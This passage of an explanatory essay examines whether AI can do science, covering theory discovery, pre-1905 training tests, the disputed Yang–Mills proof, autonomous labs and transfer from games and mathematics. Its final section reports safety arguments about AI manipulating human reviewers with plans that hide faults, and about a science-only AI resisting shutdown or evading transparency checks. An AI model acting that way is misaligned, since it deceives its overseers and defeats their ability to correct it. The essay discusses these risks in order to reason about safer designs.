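More intelligence would not change this. By the rules of probability, new data change the odds between two theories only if one of them made the data more likely. Laws A and B predict the same pixels, so a superintelligence should give them the same odds after the video as before. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim, which is only that general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps not the leading one. A sufficiently powerful program could list it among the possible theories, but the program would have got it from its own mathematics, not from the apple, and the list would include a vast number of other theories that fit equally well. Yudkowsky adds that other objects in the picture, such as a bent blade of grass,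 could provide clues. They could reveal more about materials and forces, but they are also far too small and slow to show relativistic effects.

Other measurements separate these laws easily, so the choice of measurement matters more here than the amount of data. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple is, and its acceleration towards the Earth is about 3,600 times smaller, which rules out law A. Starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, which matches general relativity and is twice what a Newtonian calculation gives.

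Einstein didn't have the starlight measurement when he developed general relativity. One of his main clues was that gravitational and inertial mass are always equal, which Newton's theory leaves unexplained. AI-Newton found the same equality and treated it as a duplicate to delete. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses general relativity to argue that discovery is more than compressing data, because Einstein had so little data to compress. Zahavy believes that language models lack a way to invent new explanations of this kind. According to The Decoder, he accepts that a model could probably derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions. It is still an open question whether a model could come up with those assumptions.

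### Training a model on the past

The technology website Mentat describes a test proposed by Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. It involves training a model only on what people knew before 1905, giving it the puzzling experimental results of the time, and seeing whether it invents special relativity. Hassabis said that current systems "clearly can't".

Telling an ordinary language model to forget relativity wouldn't fairly test whether it could discover the theory, because such instructions don't reliably remove what a model has learned, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes. Hiding the names of theories isn't always enough either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model pairs of competing explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's ether theory, and asked which was the reinterpretation. The model chose correctly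 87% of the time when it could see the names, but only 48%, no better than chance, when they were replaced. The exception was relativity, which the model got right every time even without names, because the formula (1 − v²)^(−1/2) reveals the theory.

Several groups have therefore trained models entirely on old texts. One of the largest, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1930. Later knowledge can still leak in, for example through a modern introduction to an old book. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests TypewriterLM for such leaks with questions about 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. A correct answer about an event after 1913 suggests a leak.

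The researcher Michael Hla has tried a version of Hassabis's test. According to AI Productivity, he trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text, filtered to remove references to later physics, and then on about 2,600 older physics texts. He then gave it experimental findings from the period. Mentat reports that the answers included "flashes of relativity", but also explanations of particles in terms of steam engines and rivers.

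The example it gives is less impressive than it sounds. From experiments with light, the model concluded that light must consist of separate pieces. That resembles Einstein's work on light quanta, not relativity, and Newton, whose writing was part of the model's physics training, had already argued that light was made of particles. Hla also knew which experiments had turned out to matter, while physicists in 1900 had to pick them out from many others.

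A failure is hard to interpret too. Much less text survives from before 1900 than leading models train on, so a model trained only on that text may fail because it reasons poorly in general. A convincing success would need a capable model, no leaks of later text into its training data, and a discovery that was not already close to complete in the older texts. Special relativity may not meet the last condition, because Lorentz had published many of its formulas by 1904.

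In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter design in which an expert committee picks a breakthrough without telling the developers in advance. The system then receives only the knowledge available before that discovery. This would stop developers from preparing for one famous case. But the people who assemble the texts would know what the discovery was, and would have to avoid giving it away through their selection.

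## What science needs from experiments

Hassabis's test would give a system measurements that people had already made. A system doing its own science would also have to make new ones, which cost far more than checking a proof in Lean. Yang-Hui He's *AI-driven research in pure mathematics and theoretical physics* quotes the mathematician Vladimir Arnold's description of mathematics as "the part of physics where experiments are cheap".

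Computers can check short proofs much faster than laboratories can run experiments. If Lean's kernel takes a hundredth of a second to check a short proof, one processor can check about 260 million in a month. In 2023, the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, tried 355 recipes for new materials in 17 days, or about 630 a month. At these rates, the processor produces roughly 400,000 times as many results, and renting more processors would produce even more.

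Laboratory results are also noisy, whereas the kernel gives the same answer every time, so one check is enough. Suppose one recipe makes a battery material that stores 5% more charge than another, but repeated samples of the same recipe typically vary by 10%. By a standard rule of thumb, a laboratory needs 16 × (10/5)² = 64 samples of each recipe for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A laboratory that makes 630 samples a month could compare only about five pairs of recipes in that time.

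An experiment can also test the wrong thing. In 2011, physicists in Italy found that neutrinos from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, seemed to arrive about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The measurement was repeatable, but the main cause turned out to be a badly connected optical cable. A system that learned directly from such results could mistake the effect of the cable for a property of neutrinos. When a result contradicts a theory, the fault may lie in the theory, the instrument, or an unexamined assumption.

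Trial and error is unsuitable when a single mistake could do too much damage. Harris reports an example from Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, a physicist who works on CERN's Large Hadron Collider. A person currently adjusts the magnets that keep the collider's protons on course. A program could in principle learn to do this by trial and error, but an error could send the protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe.

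### Learning in simulated physics

Silver's answer, on the same panel, was to use reinforcement learning where mistakes are small, so that a system learns to avoid the big ones. For physics, that could mean practising in a simulator, where melting a beam pipe damages no real equipment.

Learning in a simulator could work much as it does in Go. For example, the program might simulate a pendulum one metre long, predict the time of a full swing, and receive a higher reward the closer it gets to the simulator's answer of 2.0 seconds. If it then guesses that the time is proportional to the length, it predicts 8 seconds for a four-metre pendulum, but the simulator gives 4.0. After enough trials, it should learn that the time grows with the square root of the length. A computer can simulate many thousands of swings in the time a real pendulum takes to complete one.

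Training in simulation can produce skills that work in real machines. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported training a controller in simulation for a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnets. The controller then ran the 19 magnetic coils of the real tokamak in Lausanne and held the plasma in several shapes. The researchers knew from physicists' studies of real plasmas that the simulator described some conditions badly, so they penalised the controller for entering those conditions during training.

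A simulator can only return the consequences of the laws people put into it. Those consequences can be new and useful, since nobody can work out in their head what 19 coils will do to a plasma, but they can't show that the laws are false. For example, the point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun moves about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. However long a program trained in a Newtonian simulator, it would be rewarded for leaving out this discrepancy. Astronomers discovered it with telescopes, and general relativity later explained it.

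Theory alone can sometimes reveal that two accepted laws conflict. Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism gave light a fixed speed, whereas in Newton's mechanics every speed depends on the observer. A program could detect this conflict without an experiment, but it would still need measurements to find out which law to change.

Cranmer advised looking for problems where the existing theory is less complete. Particle physics already predicts some quantities to many decimal places, so a replacement theory would be hard to find. He thought the movement of air in the atmosphere was a better subject, because no one has derived a simple description of its large-scale behaviour from first principles.

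### Proving that Yang–Mills theory exists

Physicists can trust a theory for decades without a proof that it makes mathematical sense. Yang–Mills theory, from 1954, describes all the fundamental forces except gravity. Physicists often calculate with it by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points in a finite box. Mathematicians want to know whether the answers approach definite, consistent values as the points get closer together and the box grows without limit. If they do, and the result satisfies certain axioms, the theory "exists". 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains that this question rarely mattered to physicists because they had well-tested approximations and simulations.

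The existence proof that OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 is for pure Yang–Mills theory, which contains the particles that carry a force but not the matter they act on. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* by Peter Woit of Columbia University, dates the written proof to 9 September and the finished Lean version to 16 October. The proof builds on the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. A committee of physicists chaired by the Nobel prizewinner David Gross examined it. According to Mint, the committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November and released about a million lines of Lean. The committee said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

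The kernel could check the code, but people had to decide whether the theorem was about Yang–Mills theory. A complicated construction might, for instance, describe particles that never interact. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to rule out such problems. The submission passed the stronger tests they wrote, but they found that it did not properly credit earlier work. On 25 November, after much criticism of the secrecy, they released the written proof and everything else they held.

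Critics dispute how much of the Clay problem this settles. The official description, Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, excludes a weak kind of existence proof based on compactness, unless other methods establish further properties of the result. Such a proof shows that a limit exists, but not that it is unique. For example, thelerms of the sequence 1.1, −1.01, 1.001, −1.0001 and so on stay within fixed bounds, so some selection of them must approach a limit. But every other term approaches 1 and the rest approach −1, so the limit depends on the selection. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), Woit argues that OpenAI's proof is of this excluded kind. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that, by its own account, the accompanying paper does not prove that the infinite-volume limit is unique. Jaffe sits on the committee,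 but its tests concerned whether the theory is Yang–Mills, not whether the proof meets Clay's terms.

OpenAI also claimed proofs for quantum chromodynamics (the full theory of the strong nuclear force) and for a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, the current theory of particles. The committee released these without endorsing them. Woit objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) that the second theory has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their masses.

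Witten told Mint that the existence proof was a "very important milestone" but unlikely to change how physicists work. They already trusted the theory because its predictions matched experiments with great accuracy, and the proof doesn't change those predictions. Physicists are more interested in the other half of the Clay problem, which asks for a proof of the mass gap, meaning that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass greater than zero. Witten thinks such a proof might help explain why quarks bind into protons and neutrons. He had seen no obvious obstacle to completing Balaban's programme except a shortage of people like Balaban, but he knows of no similar starting point for the mass gap. He guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

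### Theory and design without a laboratory

Models have also helped to find new results inside existing theories. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. Each possible outcome of a particle collision has an amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the probability of that outcome. Physicists had expected one type of gluon amplitude to be zero in the simplest approximation. Alfredo Guevara, Andrew Strominger and colleagues found that it isn't zero when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way.

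The physicists calculated the amplitude by hand for small numbers of gluons and got long, complicated expressions. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then took about 12 hours to prove it, and the physicists spent about a week checking the proof. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), Strominger had been sceptical because earlier versions of ChatGPT had given him clever-sounding answers that were wrong. Anthropic (2026), a competitor of OpenAI, called the ability to find such formulas useful, but pointed out that the main result was the nonzero amplitude, which would have been interesting without the formula. The special alignment requires complex-valued momenta or a space with two time dimensions, so no collider can test the formula directly, and its support comes entirely from mathematics.

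Computers can also design instruments. Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari (2025) searched for better gravitational-wave detectors, which use laser light to measure tiny stretches of space. They started with a large grid of possible mirrors, lasers and other parts, each with adjustable settings. A simulator calculated each design's noise, and an optimisation program changed the settings to reduce it. The search produced 50 designs that, in simulation, outperformed the best human plan for a next-generation detector. For some kinds of signal, the best would detect sources up to about 3.7 times as far away, and so cover up to 50 times the volume of space.

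No one has built these detectors. People chose the parts, the goal and the limits on laser power, and the simulator used known physics. Even so, the team struggled to understand some of the program's designs. Adhikari told *Quanta Magazine* that an early one had an extra three-kilometre ring for the light, which seemed pointless until the team connected it to a decades-old theoretical idea for reducing quantum noise. Krenn's approach has worked in a smaller experiment. In 2024, physicists in Nanjing built an arrangement that his group's software had proposed for linking the quantum states of separate photons.

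CritPt, a benchmark, tests whether language models can do theoretical work of this kind. More than 50 physicists contributed 71 problems based on unpublished research, with answers that a program can check, such as numbers, formulas or code. At its launch in September 2025, the best model, GPT-5, solved about 5% of them, or about 10% when it could run code. Those scores predate the 2026 results described here, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. A higher score would still leave much of physics untested, because every problem has an answer that a physicist already knows.

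### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

The idea of automating the whole cycle of hypothesis and experiment is older than language models. In 2009, Ross King and colleagues described Adam, a robot at Aberystwyth University in Wales that studied baker's yeast. Biologists knew of some chemical reactions in the yeast but didn't know which genes produced the enzymes responsible. Adam used a logical model of the yeast's chemistry to propose a gene for such an enzyme. If the proposal was right, yeast without that gene should grow differently when given certain nutrients. Adam chose strains and nutrients to test this, grew the yeast, measured its growth and analysed the results.

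The robot tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and found statistical support for 12 that had no previous evidence. People had written its model of yeast, collected the strains and chosen the type of question. A technician kept it supplied, and the researchers confirmed key conclusions by hand.

The A-Lab's robots mixed powders, heated them and recorded how the products scattered X-rays. Programs identified the products from the scattering patterns and suggested a new recipe when one failed. The targets came from databases of materials that computers had predicted to be stable. In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported that the laboratory had made 41 of 58 new compounds in 17 days.

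Chemists led by Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They found that the software often interpreted the X-ray patterns badly and treated each element as occupying its own positions in the crystal, whereas in real materials two elements often share positions at random. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, agreed that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots had still made real powders without help, but the verifier was the weak part because it had to infer a structure from a pattern that several structures could explain.

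More recent systems use language models to plan. In 2025, the non-profit FutureHouse described Robin, which read the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed treating it by helping retinal cells clear away debris. Robin suggested drugs to test, people carried out all the experiments, and Robin analysed the results. It picked out ripasudil, an existing eye drug that increased this activity in cells. The result justifies further study, but a drug that works on cells in a dish may not improve a patient's sight.

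In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a more automated project. GPT-5 designed mixtures for producing a protein without living cells, Ginkgo's robots tested them, and the results went back to the model for the next round. After about 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making the protein was 40% below the previous best. Software rejected designs the robots could not carry out, and staff prepared and loaded the chemicals. People also chose a goal that was easy to measure, and the project tested only one protein.

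Those 36,000 mixtures were tested in six rounds. Robots can test thousands of mixtures at once, but a planner can learn from a round only after it ends. By comparison, AlphaGo Zero updated its network hundreds of thousands of times in its first three days.

### Whether better reasoning can replace experiments

The writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2008 that intelligence can't cure diseases by thought alone, because someone has to do experiments and living things take time to respond. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, accepts in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that experiments take time and that some fields lack data, but he expects powerful AI to choose better experiments and invent better instruments. He thinks it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

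One of Amodei's examples is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists now use to edit genes. Biologists knew of it in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it this way. The delay suggests that good ideas were scarce. It is weaker evidence that experiments were not scarce, because biologists spent part of that time doing the experiments that showed what CRISPR does in bacteria.

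Reasoning can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed, but only to a point. Suppose one of 1,000 equally likely genes causes a disease. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average. If a single experiment can show whether the gene is in any chosen group, testing half of the remaining genes each time takes only about 10. No strategy can reliably do better with yes-or-no experiments, because nine of them have only 512 possible sets of results, too few to distinguish 1,000 genes. If each result is wrong 10% of the time, the minimum rises to about 19, and if it is wrong 40% of the time, to about 340.

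The planner can do better only if it has prior information about the genes. If the evidence in earlier papers rules out all but eight of them, three perfect experiments are enough. A system that has read the whole literature should help most with narrowing the list in this way. Needing so few experiments also depends on being able to test genes in groups. A chemist who has to make each candidate material separately can't halve the list with one experiment, and has to rely on theory to put the best candidates first.

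Fundamental physics may benefit less. Kevin Goldstein of the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg expects the best mathematicians and theoretical physicists to be machines within five years, according to Head Topics. But he considers a theory of quantum gravity highly unlikely in the near future, mainly because experiments can't easily reach the energies where its effects would appear. His colleague Vishnu Jejjala adds that someone still has to choose the right principles for quantum gravity, whereas for Yang–Mills the theory was known, a strategy existed and a computer could check every line.

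In medicine, even a single well-chosen experiment can take years. To learn whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years, researchers normally have to wait ten years. A blood test that predicted the outcome after one year would shorten later trials, and an AI might find a promising one in existing records. But researchers would need evidence that changing the test result with a drug also prevents the disease, and the first such evidence would probably have to come from a long trial.

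## Whether skill at games and proofs carries over to other work

Many researchers once expected that only a program with general intelligence could master chess. In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Douglas Hofstadter guessed in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program able to beat anyone would be so general that it might find chess boring and prefer to discuss poetry.

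Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and could do nothing but play chess. Perhaps winning did require general intelligence, but it came from the programmers and grandmasters who supplied the machine's chess knowledge. AlphaZero learned its strategy by self-play instead, and it was no more general. DeepMind trained a separate network for each of its three games. The chess network takes an 8 by 8 board and gives probabilities for 4,672 moves, while the Go network takes a 19 by 19 board and gives probabilities for 362, so neither can accept the other's positions. When DeepMind and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik explored nine altered versions of chess, including one without castling, they trained AlphaZero from scratch for each.

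Whether this counts as a failure of transfer depends on what is supposed to carry over.

- A trained system could carry its skill to a new task. AlphaZero's networks don't.
- A training method could work on a new task, with a new system that starts again. AlphaZero's method worked for three games, and AlphaProof used its search and training loop for proofs.
- Practice on problems with a verifier could improve a model that is already general. A language model might get better at algebra by playing poker, for example, if it already knows some algebra and poker teaches it to reason more carefully.

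The success of AlphaZero's method doesn't show that any one system became more general, because people had to supply a new environment and reward for each task. Language models are easier to test for gains in generality, since they can attempt almost any task before and after practicing on games or proofs.

### Practice on games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had language models play noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker and a trading game against themselves. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move and were rewarded only for the result of the game. On eight tests unrelated to the games, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model trained only to predict text, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model reached only 39.7%.

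In the poker game, each player puts in one chip and receives one of three cards. A player who holds the jack and faces a bet can fold and lose one chip, or call and lose two, since the jack never wins. Working this out means going through the cases, which is also useful in mathematics. Liu and colleagues used another language model to label the reasoning, and found case-by-case analysis in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions late in training. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of games and 28% of mathematics solutions. These figures are consistent with the habits carrying over, but they don't prove that the games caused the habits seen in mathematics.

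Models that had already had other training gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already trained to follow instructions, gained 2.0 points, and a DeepSeek model already trained to reason gained 1.4. Much of the untrained model's gain may therefore have come from learning to reason at length before answering, which it could have learned in other ways. Six of the eight tests were also in mathematics, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of work.

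Some of what a model learns from a game isn't useful elsewhere. *Stratagem* (2026) gives the example of "King beats Queen", a rule that wins at cards but doesn't help with an equation. One remedy is to train on more games. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model invent 26 new ones. A second model wrote its own program for each game from the same rules, and the researchers discarded a game if the two programs ever gave different winners. With the amount of training data fixed, going from 4 families of games to 23 raised the average score on 13 reasoning tests from 59.1% to 63.5%.

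But self-play contributed little to the overall improvement. Qwen3-4B-Base started at 45.5% and reached 62.5% by imitating how a model eight times its size played the games. Self-play then added 2.4 points, and at most 2.8 for any of the four models tested. Imitating the same larger model on ordinary logic and mathematics problems gave 60.8%, nearly as much as the games. For one of the four models, Mistral-Nemo, ordinary problems worked better than games by 5.8 points. The larger model's reasoning therefore seems to have mattered more than the games themselves.

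Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *GlyphBench*. They trained a model by reinforcement learning on 100 text-based games, with no imitation stage. The model then solved 63.48% of a set of unfamiliar reasoning problems, more than after similar training on mathematics or code. But the problems were automatically generated puzzles from Reasoning Gym, and such puzzles resemble games more than most work does.

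### Practice on mathematics

Mathematics is a common subject for reinforcement learning because a program can check many of the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available models that were good at mathematics. For most of them, the gains in mathematics did not carry over to other subjects. Gains carried over better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate worked solutions, but the models also differed in size, design and data.

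Huan and colleagues therefore trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. Another learned by reinforcement learning, rewarded only for correct final answers. Each score in the table is an average over four tests.

| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
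| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, code, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions and common sense | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both greatly improved the model's mathematics, but imitation cut its scores in conversation and common sense by more than half. Imitation probably did this by changing how the model wrote on every kind of task. When the researchers asked for a resignation email, imitation had noticeably changed the model's preference for 158 of the words and word fragments in its response, compared with 14 for reinforcement learning. Imitation often favoured words like "Wait" and "Hmm", which suit a difficult calculation better than an email.

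The gains in science, code, planning and medicine are less impressive than they look. On the planning test, the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 with reinforcement learning and to 68.6 with imitation. A jump that large after training only on mathematics suggests that the original model often failed to give its answer in the required form. Without that test, reinforcement learning still raises the average from 36.6 to 46.2, which indicates some transfer, but imitation raises it only to 37.5.

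*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) shows how much the format of answers can affect a model's score. A model that practised finding counterexamples to false statements improved from 13% to 65% on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. Its score rose to 55% in the imitation stage, which taught it to put answers where the marking program could find them. Reinforcement learning added the last 10 points, which are better evidence of improved reasoning.

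#### Whether the practice has to be checkable

Reinforcement learning can use a reward model instead of a verifier. A reward model is a network trained on human preferences that scores a whole answer without access to the correct one. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same learning algorithm and 5,000 prompts for each.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME (harder competition problems) | Science | Code | Conversation |
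|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 43.4 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics with a verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 43.4 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 49.0 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics greatly improved the model's code but did not improve its science. Training on chat improved mathematics and code about as much as training on mathematics did, and improved conversation far more. On MATH-500, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6% with mathematics training and to 20.0% with chat training. Answers in the wrong format were rare throughout, so better formatting doesn't explain the gains in mathematics.

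So practice on checkable problems can help a general model with other work, but this may not be because the problems are checkable. A plausible explanation is that both methods helped the model use abilities it already had from training on text. A verifier is useful mainly because it needs few resources and doesn't depend on human opinion, whereas the reward model in the chat experiment was trained on a large number of human judgements.

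### Practice without any language

All these models learned from human text before they practised. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) reversed the order in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. They first trained new networks to predict changing patterns on a 12 by 12 grid of cells, each in one of ten colours. A small neural network with random settings provides the rule for how the colours change at each step. Every sequence has a different rule, so the model can't memorise the answers and has to work out the rule from earlier steps.

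Models trained on 164 million tokens of these patterns and then on ordinary text reached the same accuracy at predicting text up to 1.6 times as fast as models not trained on the patterns. Their final perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, was about 4–6% lower in most runs. A 5% reduction is like choosing among 19 equally likely tokens instead of 20. The patterns also worked better as a first stage than ten times as much text.

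Of these results, this is the clearest evidence that something useful can carry over from data with no human content. Lee and colleagues traced most of the benefit to the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate one position in a sequence to others. But the improvement in reasoning was small. With 32 attempts per problem, one model solved 37.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 36.6% without training on the patterns. The models also still needed text. In the largest run, training on the patterns was followed by training on 98 billion tokens of text, about 600 times as many tokens as the patterns had provided.

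### The Mathematical Olympiad from 2024 to 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad allows a rough comparison between specialised and general systems, since both have attempted its problems.

| Year | System | Type | Score out of 42 | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Specialised, with formal proofs | 28 | Two former gold medallists |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | General language model | 35 | The organisers |
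| 2025 | An experimental OpenAI model | General language model | 35 | Three former medallists |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | Language model | 42 | The organisers |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | Design not described | 42 | The organisers |

A year after AlphaProof's slow attempt, which relied on problems translated by hand, general models did better while working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. By 2026, two Chinese companies had reported full marks, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved (The Straits Times, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, 2026). The companies also had a time limit, but they received the problems after the contestants had finished.

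In 2026 the investor Deedy Das reported full marks for four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot AI and the mathematics specialist Axiom Math. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that Das ran this test himself and that agents based on Claude marked the answers. These scores are weaker evidence than the official ones because Claude was marking a model from its own developer, Anthropic.

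General models overtook AlphaProof within a year, but this doesn't show that specialised systems had reached their limit. Aristotle, which produces proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six problems in 2025. The problems change every year, and the companies have not published enough about their computing to allow a fair comparison. Now that several systems have scored full marks, the contest can't show which approach is better.

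### Whether general ability came first

One could conclude from the Olympiad that models first became good at reasoning in general and then succeeded at mathematics, as people had once expected to happen with chess. The results of 2026 fit this explanation fairly well, since the models behind the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs could also write software and discuss literature. They drew on ideas from distant fields, which a system confined to one subject would lack. The chat experiment fits too, because the model's mathematics improved without training aimed at mathematics.

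But the developers of these models also worked on mathematical ability directly. Google said in 2025 that it had given its Olympiad model a selection of worked solutions and general hints on how to approach the problems. The chat experiment also weakly suggests that practice in the subject matters more for harder problems. On the AIME problems, mathematics training beat chat training by 2.6 percentage points, though that is only two or three of the 90 problems.

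A system can also succeed at mathematics without much general ability. AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard but couldn't hold a conversation, and many of the models Huan and colleagues tested had got better at mathematics but worse at other tasks.

Finally, models that are strong at mathematics can be mediocre at other tasks. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested OpenAI's models on Craftax, a game in which the player gathers resources and explores nine floors of a dungeon. With a text map of the game, written guidance and the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol earned an average of 15.8% of the possible reward. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, earned 51.4% in a single trial, which isn't enough for a reliable estimate.

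The evidence fits better with a mixture of broad training on text and practice with a verifier. The training on text supplies the concepts and makes some early attempts succeed, and the practice then makes success more reliable. How much each contributes to solving a research problem is unknown, because nobody outside the companies can train one of their models without the mathematics and see which abilities it lacks.

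### An AI that knows science but not people

Whether these skills transfer also matters for a proposal to make advanced AI safer. An AI that understands people well could learn to manipulate them, so some researchers have suggested building one that understands science but knows as little about people as possible.

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for this in their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*. Kumar was a researcher at DeepMind, and Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. By "human models" they mean anything an AI learns about human preferences, thinking or behaviour. Much safety research relies on such models because it tries to make AI learn what people want. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more work on designs without human models, alongside the usual approach.

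Their main reason is that people can check an AI's work more reliably if it hasn't learned what they approve of. Suppose an AI designs a city's transport system and people review the plan. If the AI hasn't learned what reviewers approve of, a bad plan will look good only by accident. An AI that has may produce a plan that pleases them but has faults they won't notice.

Suppose half of an AI's plans are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones. An approved plan then has a 90% chance of being good. If the AI has learned to make bad plans attractive, so that reviewers approve 80% of them instead of 10%, that chance falls to 53%.

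Kumar and Garrabrant also worried that an AI pursuing a slightly wrong version of human values might create something terrible for people, such as a world full of suffering. An AI that knows nothing about people has less reason to do so.

#### STEM AI

Evan Hubinger, then also at MIRI, describes a specific version called STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to make sure the model isn't reasoning about anything else.

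Hubinger judges each proposal on four points: whether people would want a powerful system to pursue the training goal (outer alignment), whether the trained system pursues that goal (inner alignment), whether the system would be affordable to train, and whether it would be useful enough to compete with less cautious designs.

STEM AI does poorly on outer alignment. A system that cared only about solving scientific problems might want more computers and resist being switched off, since both would help it solve more. The hope is that it never thinks about the outside world enough to form such plans. Even then, it could design another AI that does, so the transparency tools would have to catch that too. Its cost was hard to judge in 2020, because nobody knew how far machine learning would get in science.

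The system would also be no use for many jobs, such as teaching or running a company. One reply is that science alone could be valuable enough, for example if it led to new medicines or materials.

Another objection is that keeping an AI ignorant of people makes it harder to supervise. A person who corrects an AI's reasoning necessarily reveals something about what people want, so a strict ban on human models rules out much of this feedback, and the loss could outweigh the benefit. Formal mathematics largely avoids this problem because the proof checker Lean can provide the feedback. Projects in medicine or engineering could not rely on a proof checker in the same way.

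Keeping information about people out of the data is also difficult. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models seems hard in practice. Even a library of theorems reflects which questions people found interesting and how they like to explain things. Knowing which theorems people like is still a long way from knowing how to deceive them, but this is less reassuring in medicine, where the data include patients' behaviour.

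### Enough transfer for science, but not too much

STEM AI needs a system that can apply what it learns across the sciences without also becoming good at understanding people. No system described so far has clearly shown this combination.

The programs that learned without human text easily meet the safety condition. AlphaZero and Minimo learned nothing about people, but AlphaZero only plays three games and Minimo only proves beginners' exercises. AI-Newton found real laws, but only in simulated experiments that people had designed. All three programs have narrow abilities, so they don't show that a broad scientific system would learn as little about people.

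The language models that have produced important mathematics don't meet the condition, because they learned from human text. Restricting their later training to mathematics doesn't change that. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, mathematics training alone raised the conversation score from 4.3 to 29.9. In the study by Huan and colleagues, reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved conversation and common sense. Both models had already read a great deal about people, so these results show that scientific practice can make it easier for a model to use that knowledge, not that algebra teaches it.

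A compromise would be to train only on scientific text. Researchers at Meta came close to this in 2022 with Galactica, a language model they trained mainly on papers, textbooks and reference works. It outperformed two larger general models on a broad collection of language tests. This result is encouraging for science, but it weakens the safety proposal because scientific writing evidently contains a good deal of general knowledge. Papers also contain arguments, persuasion and descriptions of human behaviour.

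AlphaProof is probably the nearest thing to a successful STEM AI. It practised only on mathematics and had no need to understand people, but it relied on Gemini, a general model, to translate problems and suggest answers. Developers could have a general model prepare the problems and a separate, narrower model solve them. This would protect against manipulation by the prover but not by the system as a whole, because the general model would still know about people.

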